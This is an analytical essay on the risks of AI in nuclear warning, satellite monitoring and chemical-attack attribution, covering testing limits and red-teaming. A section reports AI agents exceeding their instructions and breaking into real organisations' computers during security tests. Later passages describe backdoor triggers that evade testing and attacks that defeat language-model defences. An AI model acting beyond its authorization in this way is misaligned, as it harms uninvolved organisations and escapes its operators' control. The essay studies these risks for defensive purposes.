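The comparison with stock-market flash crashes may also exaggerate the danger. Shares change hands in milliseconds, while ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move, which gives people time to intervene. The fastest loops are in cyber defence, jamming and missile defence, and perhaps in the automated protection of satellites. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues knew of no accidental war and found that military accidents had often raised tensions without leading to escalation. Nobody has recorded a flash war since. But this record comes almost entirely from forces that people ran at human speed, so it is weaker evidence about clashes between automated forces.

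### Agents nobody ordered to attack

The programs in the invented case at least stayed within their rules, but an AI agent may not. When the obvious route to its goal fails, it tries others, and it may use a password it has found or a computer that its operator never meant it to touch. On a badly configured test network, the agent may have no way to tell a practice target from a real one.

AI agents outside the military have already attacked real organisations without permission. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into such organisations' computers during security tests. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that they were probably responsible.

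A nuclear command network is much harder to reach than a company that does business online. But O'Brien notes that commercial firms carry a growing share of military communications, so an agent could disrupt nuclear command without entering its most protected parts.

In proposals that The Straits Times reports alongside Jiang's, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution describes how an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country it attacked might struggle to tell whether the attack had been ordered. If a nuclear network were involved, leaders might have minutes to decide, whereas OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, even with full access to its own records.

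Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems, and Jiang wants a hotline for incidents. Both proposals depend on whether each government would believe the other. A state whose agent had attacked without orders would say it was an accident, but so would a state that had ordered the attack, so the denial alone is almost useless as evidence. Each real accident also makes later false claims of an accident more plausible. Sharing the agent's logs would be more convincing, but it would reveal how the agent got in, and few armed forces would disclose that during a crisis.

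## Satellites and space operations

An accidental clash between automated forces would be especially dangerous in space, because some satellites serve both nuclear commanders and conventional forces. American satellites detect launches and nuclear explosions, and carry orders. Hays says the sensors for nuclear explosions are mostly aboard the GPS navigation satellites. GPS also supplies the precise time that computers need to combine reports from different sensors. A long-range missile travels at about seven kilometres a second, so a radar whose clock is one second wrong will place it about seven kilometres from its true position, and software might then count one missile as two.

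Acton (2018) wrote in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* that once older systems retired, the United States would rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces. General John Hyten, a former head of STRATCOM, called the infrared satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is now adding many smaller satellites in several orbits, which should make the loss of any one less serious. But Hays points out that these newer networks lack the older satellites' nuclear certification, and asks how much weight their lower-quality data should get.

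### How a conventional attack can look nuclear

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, set out the main danger in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). His shorter summary, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018), gives an example that goes roughly like this:

1. Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Europe. The American early-warning system, which watches for a nuclear attack, also helps missile defences intercept Russia's conventional missiles.
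2. The defences work well, so Russia attacks the warning system to get its missiles through. Acton calls this an "incidental attack", because the damage to nuclear warning is a side effect.
3. Russia might also blind the system before a limited nuclear strike on the United States, so that American interceptors couldn't stop it. Washington can't easily tell the two motives apart and may prepare for a nuclear strike that isn't coming.
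4. Even if Washington guesses the motive correctly, it has lost sensors that it would need to find mobile missiles and shoot down warheads if the war turned nuclear. Leaders may feel that they have to act while they still can.

Acton thinks the United States might respond with nuclear weapons, but that threats or conventional strikes deep inside Russia or China are more likely. An American strike on Chinese or Russian warning systems could also look like the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton adds that such a strike would frighten China more if it planned to launch under attack. China may be moving toward that policy. According to a 2025 Pentagon assessment cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, China has radars and infrared satellites meant to allow a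 counterstrike before incoming missiles land.

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* replies that states have struck dual-capable systems without causing a nuclear war, and that an enemy may leave such systems alone because attacking them is too risky. The first point has some recent support. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. A similar attack by the United States would be much harder for Russia to interpret.

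This argument does not require AI, but AI matters at the third step, where someone has to work out what happened to the satellite and why.

### What the software does now

Automation is well justified in space tracking because people can't follow tens of thousands of objects by hand. Ten thousand satellites form about 50 million pairs that might collide. Ordinary orbital calculations rule out nearly all of these pairs without AI. SpaceX reported that its Starlink satellites, which steer themselves around most hazards, made about 144,000 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the six months to May 2025, or about one every two minutes.

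Self-steering satellites can also alarm other operators. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that two Starlink satellites had come dangerously close to its space station. China said one had been manoeuvring continuously, so its controllers couldn't predict the satellite's path. The United States replied that there had been no significant risk of a collision.

The US Space Force uses a system called Machina to run more than 40 telescopes and search their images for satellites and debris. The Space Force also gets manoeuvre-detection data from LeoLabs, which has its own radar network, according to ExecutiveBiz's *LeoLabs Launches AI-Powered Delta System for Space Threat Detection*. LeoLabs says its newer Delta product uses AI to recognize threats in orbit, but this is a vendor's description, not a test result. US Space Command, which directs military operations in space,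 has described a language model called SpaceBot that helps its staff with planning.

More ambitious uses are still plans or research. Hays describes a future network in which AI would combine data from American and allied radars and decide which radar should track which missile, even after some radars were damaged. In May 2026 the Space Force opened an AI research programme at Stanford University that covers sensor fusion, computing in orbit and autonomous operations (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force to Advance Data-Driven Space Operations With Stanford-Based AI Accelerator*). China's plans are less clear, but the Jamestown Foundation finds interest there in merging data from different sensors, and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. It warns that merging the data could weaken the independent check that two kinds of sensor provide.

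### Golden Dome

Officials discuss automation most freely when describing Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, wants it to be "layered, integrated, and automated", according to *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026). Major General Mark Piper, a senior NORAD officer, wants an automated network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the shield's command system. An "automated" system could still run on rule-based software rather than AI, and it might or might not require a person to approve each shot.

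Very little of Golden Dome's full design exists yet. The task force preparing the system for use expects to have initial cyber protection, including software that passively looks for anomalies, by the end of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. The first stage is due by 2028 and might add little to the existing interceptors in Alaska. The full version is due by 2035. La Nación reports that the Space Force plans to demonstrate space-based interceptors in 2028 and has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies.

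These dates may change depending on funding. The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost at more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years, though Guetlein says the office costed a different system. Novelly (2026) reports in *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* that he has also warned there is "no Golden Dome" unless Congress makes the funding a priority.

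The orbiting interceptors would create the greatest pressure to automate. A long-range missile's engines burn for about three to five minutes, and a satellite needs about one minute to detect them. That leaves two to four minutes to identify the missile, decide to shoot and get an interceptor to it. A person might be able to decide in time, but each minute spent deciding would mean that interceptors had to be closer, so more of them would be needed. The most obvious error would be to mistake a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew for a missile. Shooting down such a rocket would be a far smaller disaster than launching a nuclear missile by mistake, but the country that lost it might think a war had started.

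### A warning satellite falls silent

Suppose an American infrared satellite 36,000 kilometres up stops transmitting during a naval stand-off. A Chinese satellite has been drifting towards it for nine days and is now 40 kilometres away. Each of the explanations below for the loss of signal is possible.

| Explanation | Useful data | How an anomaly detector could misrank it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | The satellite's last health readings and the record of similar satellites | A sudden fault leaves normal readings, which the detector counts against a fault |
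| Debris | Tracks of fragments, or a change in orbit or spin | Sensors miss small debris, so nobody predicted a collision |
| Solar activity | Radiation measurements and trouble on nearby satellites | Severe storms are rare in the training data, and several failures at once look coordinated |
| Jamming | Noise at the ground station, and whether another station can hear the satellite | The detector sees only missing data, as it would if the satellite were dead |
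| Intrusion on the ground | Records of logins and commands | The intruder used valid commands |
| Attack by the nearby satellite | Its track, and images of both satellites | The approach is the most visible oddity, so this explanation goes to the top |

Some of this evidence takes a long time to arrive. A Chinese weather satellite partly broke up in March 2021, and an American astronomer noticed only five months later that a catalogue entry linked the damage to a piece of an old Russian rocket. In 2010 the commercial satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands and drifted past other satellites for months with its transmitter on. Solar activity was suspected at first, but the satellite's operator never fully established the cause.

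A close approach doesn't prove hostility, because a satellite sent to inspect another may follow the same path as one sent to attack it until the last moment. After the American warning satellite DSP-23 failed in 2008, the United States sent two small satellites to inspect it.

A detector could also produce the wrong result because its model of normal traffic is out of date. Suppose the United States has six warning satellites, each falls silent for an innocent reason once a year, and a foreign satellite is near each one on 10 percent of days. An innocent silence will then coincide with a nearby foreign satellite 0.6 times a year (6 × 0.1). If a real attack involving both signs happens once a century, or 0.01 times a year, the chance that a given case is an attack is about 1.6 percent (0.01 / 0.61).

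If the detector had been trained on older data, from when foreign satellites came close on only 0.1 percent of days, it would estimate 0.006 chance coincidences a year and put the probability of an attack at about 63 percent (0.01 / 0.016). Its calculation would be sound and its readings of both satellites accurate. In a grave crisis, when an attack might be a hundred times more likely, 63 percent would be correct even with the new traffic (1 / 1.6), so a commander can't dismiss the estimate just because it is high.

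When a satellite goes silent, nobody has to decide within minutes, because ground radars are still working and no missile has been seen. The United States could ask another station to listen for the satellite's signal, check nearby satellites for storm damage, and call Beijing. The danger grows if a radar then reports a launch, because the satellite can't confirm or contradict it.

### Why the models are brittle

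Observations of objects in space are sparse. Optical telescopes need darkness and clear skies, and they usually measure an object's direction but not its distance. With only a few measurements, a small engine burn can look like a tracking error, and an object that manoeuvres between observations may turn up somewhere unexpected with no record of how it got there. *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator* (2025) describes models that treat manoeuvre detection as a classification problem, like face recognition.

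There are also hardly any hostile acts to train models on. The destructive anti-satellite tests that states have acknowledged were all against their own satellites, so developers train models to find unusual behaviour and hope that this will include hostile behaviour. *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (2025) compares five such detectors on public orbital data, looking for signs that might precede military action. Each learns a satellite's usual pattern and flags departures from it. This could help analysts, but a satellite may also change its pattern because it is avoiding debris or running out of fuel.

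A rival can mislead a detector without hacking anything. If its satellites make dozens of harmless close approaches, a detector that keeps learning will come to treat them as normal and may miss a later one that is an attack. A detector that never updates avoids this problem but becomes outdated as traffic grows. The number of working satellites has risen from about 2,000 in 2018 to well over 10,000. Solar storms can also disrupt normal traffic patterns. During the great storm of May 2024, thousands of satellites fired their engines at about the same time to stay in their orbits.

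Models that read satellite images have shown a similar weakness in tests. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained a model to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use in images taken before 2013. It was right about 60 percent of the time on other images from the same years, 53 percent on images from 2016 onwards, and only 32 percent on the later images from Africa, even though nobody was trying to fool it. A military model would have better images and more specialised training, but its average accuracy could hide the same kind of gap.

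Computing power on board is limited too, because chips that survive radiation tend to be slow and every calculation uses electricity and produces heat. *CLIF* (2026) tests a way around this for networks of satellites that communicate by radio or laser. On the ground, engineers train a small detector for each satellite, partly with simulated data, so the satellite only has to run it. One version, called an isolation forest, splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a new reading from the rest, which is fewer for unusual readings.

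The researchers set each alarm threshold so that 0.5 percent of normal readings would exceed it. If 1,000 satellites each checked four links once a minute, they would produce about 20 false alarms a minute (4,000 × 0.005), and more if conditions differed from the simulation. Operators would have to require repeated alarms, or agreement between satellites, before alerting a general.

False alarms matter much less if the software is only used to select cases for experts to review. *New AI Model Enhances Space Safety By Monitoring Satellites* (Rao, 2026) describes a model that analyzes how a satellite's brightness changes as it reflects sunlight. It identifies unusual patterns 88 percent of the time and passes them to human experts. Suppose ten of 10,000 satellites are behaving oddly and the model also flags 1 percent of the normal ones. Experts would get about 109 cases, nine of them real.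 Most of the alerts would be false, but experts could check all 109 satellites in a night, which they could never do for 10,000.

AI can also help diagnose satellite faults. The Aerospace Corporation and Google have built a trial tool that combines a satellite's health readings with data from its ground stations to help engineers tell a real fault from a passing event, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations*. If such a tool could show within minutes that a warning satellite had gone silent because of a failing battery, not an attack, it would remove a reason for war. Diagnosis may be the most valuable use of AI in military space operations, and it doesn't require giving AI the authority to fire weapons.

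### Jamming, spoofing and the Viasat attack

An enemy can make a satellite useless without touching it. Jamming drowns its signal in noise, and spoofing replaces the signal with a false one. GPS is an easy target because its signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground. In spring 2024 Finnair stopped flying to Tartu in Estonia for a month after GPS interference prevented two of its aircraft from landing. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to fake, and the AEHF satellites that carry nuclear orders are designed to resist jamming.

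Ground equipment is often easier to attack than satellites. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's armed forces. The satellite was unharmed. According to Viasat, the intruders got in through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that managed the modems, and sent them commands that overwrote their memory.

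Each command was legitimate, so software that checked only for forbidden commands would have missed the attack. Software that flagged the same command going to thousands of modems at once might have caught it, though routine updates can look similar. An intruder who got that far into the ground network of a warning satellite could also falsify the health readings that an anomaly detector depends on.

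The damage also spread well beyond Ukraine. In Germany, the wind-turbine maker Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 turbines, though nobody has shown that they were a target. If the network had also carried another state's nuclear communications, that state would have had to decide whether the loss was deliberate. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, eleven weeks after the attack.

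## Detecting and attributing a chemical attack

Establishing who carried out a chemical attack can take years, much longer than it took for the Viasat hack. But leaders come under pressure to retaliate within days.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Only four countries remain outside it, and its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. No member therefore openly runs a chemical equivalent of nuclear command to which it could add AI. The documented uses of AI are in defence: detecting a chemical, predicting where it will drift, treating the victims and working out who released it. (Fabio Urbina and colleagues warned in 2022 that AI could also help people design toxic chemicals, but that is a different problem from a failure in command.)

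Far less has been written about using AI to detect and attribute chemical attacks than about using it in nuclear command. Most of the literature describes what a tool might do for chemists, and there seem to be no public experiments on how a military staff would handle a chemical alarm from an AI system.

### The alarms of 1991

The best record of brittle chemical detection comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces feared that Iraq would use nerve agents. They had more than 12,000 M8A1 alarms, according to the Department of Defense. The M8A1 drew in air, ionised it and measured the current from heavy ions like those nerve agents form. Other substances that formed similar ions could also set it off, and GulfLINK's *New DOD report explains M8A1 chemical alarms used in Gulf War* (1997) lists aftershave, floor wax, cigarette smoke, insecticide, diesel exhaust and burning oil.

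In Kuwait in early 1991, smoke from burning oil left an oily film on chemical detectors and set them off, according to one account collected by the Department of Defense. Sand and heat caused more false alarms. Batteries that normally lasted 72 hours ran down in 30 to 32, and a low battery could also set off the alarm.

The official figure of 12,000 is the number of devices, not how many times they sounded. If each device had given just one false alarm a week, the total over six weeks of war would have been about 72,000. After an alarm, soldiers were supposed to put on protective suits and wait at least 20 minutes for a slower test. Some lost confidence in the alarms or switched them off.

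The designers made the M8A1 alarm very sensitive to give unprotected troops as much warning as possible. That was sensible for an alarm that only makes people put on masks, but it made the alarm poor evidence that an enemy had used chemical weapons. The M8A1 contained no AI, but a trained classifier could fail in the same way if its developers trained it on air from a test range and it first sampled smoke from burning oil wells in a war.

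Some false alarms had causes that better software wouldn't fix. In a record released by the Department of Defense (1997), Marine Corps reviewers blamed many false alarms from a hand-held monitor on poor maintenance, short warm-up times and inadequate training.

### When the second test is wrong too

The usual response to a doubtful alarm is to run a second test. British ministers told Parliament that troops had to confirm any apparent detection immediately using other procedures (Hansard, 1998). But a second test helps much less if whatever caused a false alarm in the first can also cause one in the second.

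American soldiers checked M8A1 alarms with a chemical kit, which GulfLINK describes as able to screen out the substances that falsely set off the alarm. Smoke and pesticides were among those substances, but PBS reports that they could also produce false positives in the kit, so the manuals required soldiers to repeat the test. A soldier standing in oil smoke could therefore get a false alarm and a false confirmation, and repeating the test in the same smoke might not help.

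More advanced equipment made mistakes too. The Fox reconnaissance vehicle carried a mass spectrometer, which identifies a chemical from the fragments its molecules break into. On 28 February 1991, a Fox crew in Kuwait got alerts for three different chemical agents within 100 metres of each other, according to DVIDS's *Suspected Chemical Incidents 'Unlikely,' Reports Conclude*. The crew's commander sent the printouts to Central Command's headquarters. The next day, a bomb-disposal team found no chemical weapons at the site. The Department of Defense's *Fox Detections in an ASP/Orchard* (1997) attributes the alerts to contaminants from the battlefield, an orchard or a nearby factory. In September 1991, DVIDS reports, another Fox sounded an alarm for the nerve agent cyclosarin when its crew tested what was probably CS, a common tear gas.

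Some of the Gulf War detections may have been real. PBS's *Detections of Chemical Weapons* lists a Czech unit's detection of sarin on 19 January 1991 by two different methods. The Pentagon later accepted Czech readings as credible but never found a source. It investigated most of the American alarms itself, and the Presidential Advisory Committee on Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses found that the Pentagon's handling of the subject had produced "an atmosphere of mistrust".

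Better engineering seems to have helped a lot. The US Army reported no false positives from the more than 6,200 newer detectors it deployed in Iraq in 2003 (ITEA, 2003). The Army was judging its own equipment, and far fewer oil wells burned in that war, but anyone selling an AI detector should still have to beat this record rather than the M8A1's.

### Combining sensors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states obey the Convention, set up a working group of 15 experts to study AI during 2025. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's main argument for using AI in detection is that it can combine readings from sensors that measure different properties of a substance. This is a chemical version of dual phenomenology.

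Software can combine the sensors' data at three stages. It can merge the raw signals, merge selected features such as the peaks in a spectrum, or classify each sensor's data separately and then weigh the results. The last method makes disagreements between sensors easiest to see. Software can also adjust each sensor's weight to suit the surroundings, for example by reducing the weight of an electrochemical sensor in dry air.

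The OPCW group is a little too confident that different sensors fail independently. The M8A1 and the chemical kit worked on different principles, but smoke could fool both. One of the group's own examples shows how software can also make sensors fail together. A commercial analyser uses infrared and Raman spectroscopy, two ways of identifying a substance from how it interacts with light. If the infrared reading points to a chlorinated compound, the software searches only chlorinated compounds when it interprets the Raman reading. The group says this greatly reduces mismatches, which is probably true when the infrared reading is right. But if the substance isn't chlorinated, the search excludes it, so the Raman reading can't correct the error.

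An adversary could try to hide a chemical attack or fake one. The group warns that an adversary could design a toxic molecule whose spectrum an AI system would classify as harmless, though this would take a skilled chemist who knew a good deal about the model. Causing a false alarm could be much easier, since insecticide would have been enough to set off an M8A1 alarm.

### Predicting the cloud and treating the victims

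In March 1991, American engineers blew up an Iraqi depot at Khamisiyah without knowing that it held chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses* reports that the CIA had solid intelligence from 1986 about the weapons but left the depot off its list of suspected sites. The CIA warned the Army a few days before the demolition, but nobody told the engineers. During the same war, soldiers received many warnings of chemicals that weren't there.

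In 1996 the Pentagon said that about 5,000 American soldiers might have been exposed to a chemical agent, according to Discover. By 2000 its estimate had risen to 101,752. Congress's auditors at the GAO concluded in *Gulf War Illnesses* (2004) that the Pentagon couldn't adequately support its findings on exposure. The modellers had made inaccurate assumptions about the amount and purity of the agent, and different models predicted very different clouds.

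The OPCW group says that AI models can now simulate the spread of a chemical in real time, which could help commanders move people to safety sooner. Faster simulation would not have fixed the Khamisiyah estimate, because a model still needs an accurate figure for how much agent escaped. An exact figure such as 101,752 can also hide how uncertain the inputs were, and a commander who sees only a sharp line on a map may send people to a place that isn't safe.

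Doctors have to start treatment before laboratory results arrive. Nerve agents and chlorine can both leave people struggling to breathe, but atropine, a standard treatment for nerve-agent poisoning, is not an antidote to chlorine. If an AI program misclassified chlorine exposure as nerve-agent poisoning, doctors could waste scarce drugs and a false nerve-agent report could enter the intelligence system. The OPCW group discusses AI mostly as a way to develop new treatments and train emergency workers, and these uses carry less of this risk.

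### Samples and spectra

A laboratory usually identifies an unknown chemical by comparing its spectrum with a library of spectra from known chemicals. If the chemical isn't in the library, the comparison fails. AI can help by predicting spectra for molecules that nobody has measured. This would be especially useful for the nerve agents that states added to the Convention's list of banned chemicals in 2020, because little public data on them exists.

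The OPCW group hopes to expand the library from thousands of known compounds to millions of hypothetical ones, but a larger library gives a sample more chances to match the wrong entry. If a sample had a one-in-a-million chance of closely resembling any given wrong entry, a library of 10,000 compounds would produce 0.01 false matches on average, while one of five million would produce five. Chemists could still identify the false matches by using other methods, or by making the suspected compound and measuring it. But someone outside the laboratory might treat the first match as the result.

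Accurate chemical analysis doesn't help if someone has tampered with the sample or replaced it. They could add a chemical to the soil, swap a container or bring a sample from somewhere else, and even a perfect classifier would just identify the planted substance. Investigators guard against this by collecting samples themselves where they can, recording everyone who handles them and sending parts of each sample to more than one laboratory.

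The working group made 16 recommendations. It wants the OPCW to build a human-in-the-loop system for processing states' declarations of their chemical activities, look for other places where AI could spot anomalies, and test models that analyse spectra or combine sensor data. It also wants the OPCW to hire AI specialists and list signs that someone is misusing AI. The group says any AI-assisted method should meet the strict standards the OPCW already applies to verification, and that specialist laboratories should help check the models against reference samples. Presenting the findings, the OPCW (2026) stressed that people should stay in control and that AI should assist experts, not replace them.

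These are proposals, and most of the systems don't exist yet. None of the 16 suggests letting AI decide who carried out an attack.

### From the chemical to the culprit

Identifying the chemical is often the easiest part of attribution. Chemists can sometimes trace a nerve agent to its maker through impurities left by production. Investigators used such evidence to link the sarin that killed people in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in 2017 to the Syrian government's former stockpile. An OPCW working group on chemical forensics met in Helsinki in June 2025, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2025).

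A classifier could learn to match the impurities in a chemical agent to its producer, but it would have very few examples to learn from. If its developers had samples from only four producers, it might attribute a fifth producer's sarin to whichever of the four made the most similar sarin. And if a rebel group used sarin stolen from an army, a correct match to the army could lead investigators to blame the army for the attack.

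Uncertainty also builds up at each step between identifying the chemical and identifying the attacker. Suppose a laboratory is 99 percent sure that a sample contains sarin. If it does, there is a 90 percent chance that the sarin came from state A's stocks, and if it did, an 80 percent chance that A's own forces used it. The chance that A attacked with sarin is then about 71 percent (0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8). A summary that kept only the laboratory's 99 percent would badly mislead a leader.

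The attack on Douma, near Damascus, shows how long the whole process can take.

| Date | What happened | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2018 | Rescuers report a chemical attack | |
| 14 April 2018 | The United States, Britain and France bomb Syrian government sites | 7 days |
| 21 April 2018 | OPCW inspectors first reach a site in Douma | 14 days |
| 6 July 2018 | Inspectors report chlorinated compounds but no nerve agent | 3 months |
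| 1 March 2019 | Inspectors conclude that the chemical was probably chlorine | nearly 11 months |
| 27 January 2023 | A separate OPCW team blames the Syrian air force | over 4 years and 9 months |

Part of the delay was political. The first inspectors had no authority to say who was responsible, and OPCW members did not vote to create that power until June 2018. The team that received it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine, killing 43 people the team could identify.

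The OPCW's evidence suggests that the three governments that bombed Syria were right about who was responsible. But in the assessment it published with the strikes, a week after the attack, the American government also said that some information pointed to sarin. That was apparently wrong, since the inspectors' laboratories found no trace of it.

Russia and Syria said that rescue workers had staged the attack, and Russia accused Britain of helping. Russia also brought Syrian witnesses to The Hague, where they said there had been no chemical attack. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical workers told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them to give false testimony to investigators.

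In a leaked document, an OPCW engineer argued that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. The later team examined this possibility with its own modelling and rejected it. The engineer's doubts were a legitimate part of the investigation, but they became useful to governments that wanted to discredit all of it.

This material would be difficult for a language model to summarise. The model could count a thousand articles repeating one official's claim as independent evidence, while the engineering dispute rests on a few long technical documents. Deepfakes would also make the videos harder to trust. A model could still help by tracing each claim to its first appearance, which would show an analyst how few independent sources there were.

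### Why the answer matters to nuclear powers

The United States has ruled out responding to a chemical attack with chemical weapons, but not with nuclear weapons. A 2011 American military manual states that the country will never use chemical weapons, according to FAS's *Military Takes “Proactive” Stance Against WMD Threats*. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) explains that the nuclear policy reviews of 2018 and 2022 both allowed for the first use of nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack on the United States or its allies. Pentagon officials said in August 2026 that this public policy would not change.

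The reviews don't define which chemical attacks would count as strategic. An attack that killed thousands in a city might qualify, but a few shells fired at soldiers almost certainly wouldn't. The officials also want more options for limited nuclear strikes, which could make a nuclear reply to a chemical attack look less disproportionate. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, argues that having more weapons for such strikes would make adversaries less willing to use theirs.

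Russia's policy is more explicit. The version it adopted in November 2024 allows a nuclear response if an enemy uses nuclear weapons "or other types of weapons of mass destruction" against Russia or its allies. It also covers such attacks on Russian forces outside the country, which the 2020 version didn't mention. Chemical weapons are normally counted as weapons of mass destruction, so the policy could allow a nuclear response to a chemical attack on Russian troops in Ukraine.

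Russia and Ukraine have each accused the other of using chemical weapons. The OPCW has found the tear gas CS in samples from the front line but has not said who used it. In 1991 the Fox vehicle apparently misidentified CS as a nerve agent. A similar error by a Russian detector could cause tear gas, which the Convention also bans in war, to be reported as a nerve-agent attack on Russian troops.

This would still be very unlikely to lead to nuclear war. Both policies permit a nuclear response without requiring one, and governments have good reasons to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they are. Before the Gulf War, James Baker, the American secretary of state, deliberately left Iraq with the impression that a chemical attack might bring nuclear retaliation, although President Bush had privately decided against it. The United States answered chemical attacks in Syria in 2017 and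 2018 with conventional missiles. A mistaken attribution is far more likely to lead to a conventional strike of this kind, and the greatest danger would be a strike on the forces of another nuclear power.

Unlike a missile alarm, a chemical attack gives the government no military reason to order a nuclear reply before the laboratories have finished their tests, because the attack doesn't destroy the country's nuclear weapons. The pressure to act sooner comes from public anger, allies and the worry that waiting will look weak.

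## Testing and technical safeguards

A government can wait for laboratory results before it answers a chemical attack, but it can't wait for similar confirmation after a missile alarm, so it has to decide in advance how far to trust its warning software. The obvious way to decide is to test the software.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a government wants to be confident that its software will cause a catastrophic false alarm less than once in 1,000 years. Engineers run the software in realistic conditions and see no failures. If failures happen randomly at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is exp(−rate × test time).

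The clean record is good evidence only if software that did fail once in 1,000 years would be unlikely to produce it. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, "unlikely" means a 5 percent chance:

exp(−rate × time) = 0.05

time = −ln(0.05) ÷ rate ≈ 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 years

A single failure during testing would raise the testing time needed to about 4,700 years. Twenty years without a failure would rule out only failure rates worse than about once in seven years.

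Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around this problem and mostly failed to find any. Engineers can run many copies of a program at once. But if the program may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, even 10,000 copies would need about 114 years. (Copies of a warning system would also mostly watch the same sky and see the same events.)

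Engineers can also fix each bug they find and predict how reliable the program will become. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

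Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. Engineers could run a missile-warning computer through 3,000 years of detections in under seven hours, but they would have to simulate most of those detections, so the result would be only as good as the simulator. This estimate assumes the 1979 rate of 78 possibly threatening detections a year, or 234,000 in total, and a tenth of a second to process each one.

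These calculations concern ordinary software, but they treat the program as a black box, so they also apply to neural networks. Safety engineers have known about the problem for decades. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognizing that such tests can rarely demonstrate extremely high reliability.

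Testing is very good at exposing bad systems. Software that gave a serious false alarm once a month on average would almost certainly give one in its first year of trials. But passing those trials would not prove that the software is safe enough for nuclear warning.

### Inputs that an enemy chooses

The 3,000-year calculation also assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the inputs the software will receive in use, an assumption that fails when an enemy chooses those inputs.

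Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that responds to one particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences. If testers tried a billion of them at random, they would have about one chance in 125,000 of hitting the trigger. The sequence might never occur by accident, so the software could run perfectly for years and still fail when the attacker chose.

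### Red-teaming

One safeguard is red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends simulated attacks on the AI system and its operators together, and separate tests of how people work with the software when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. This is a good idea because an attack that fools the model may not fool the person reading its output.

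The memo proposes testing against "known attacks", but an enemy may have a new one. Defences that stopped older attacks on language models did badly against attacks that researchers designed specifically to defeat them.

It is also hard to know when to stop testing. A method biologists use to count fish could help. Suppose two red teams work separately. One finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's weaknesses (5 ÷ 20), so its 15 are probably about a quarter of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of 60. Together the teams have found 30, so about 30 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

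A red team also can't rehearse a real nuclear crisis. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", because no current simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command in a crisis.

### Numerical risk limits

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to set a maximum acceptable risk of accidental launch, and suggest keeping it below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. They worry mainly that a promise to keep a human in the loop sounds reassuring whether or not it makes an accident less likely.

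Their model is the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe particular safety features. After a 1975 study estimated the risk of reactor accidents, they moved gradually towards setting required outcomes, and by 1986 they had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The regulators explain the approach with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet. The rule sets the height and lets the designer choose between a ripcord and an automatic release.

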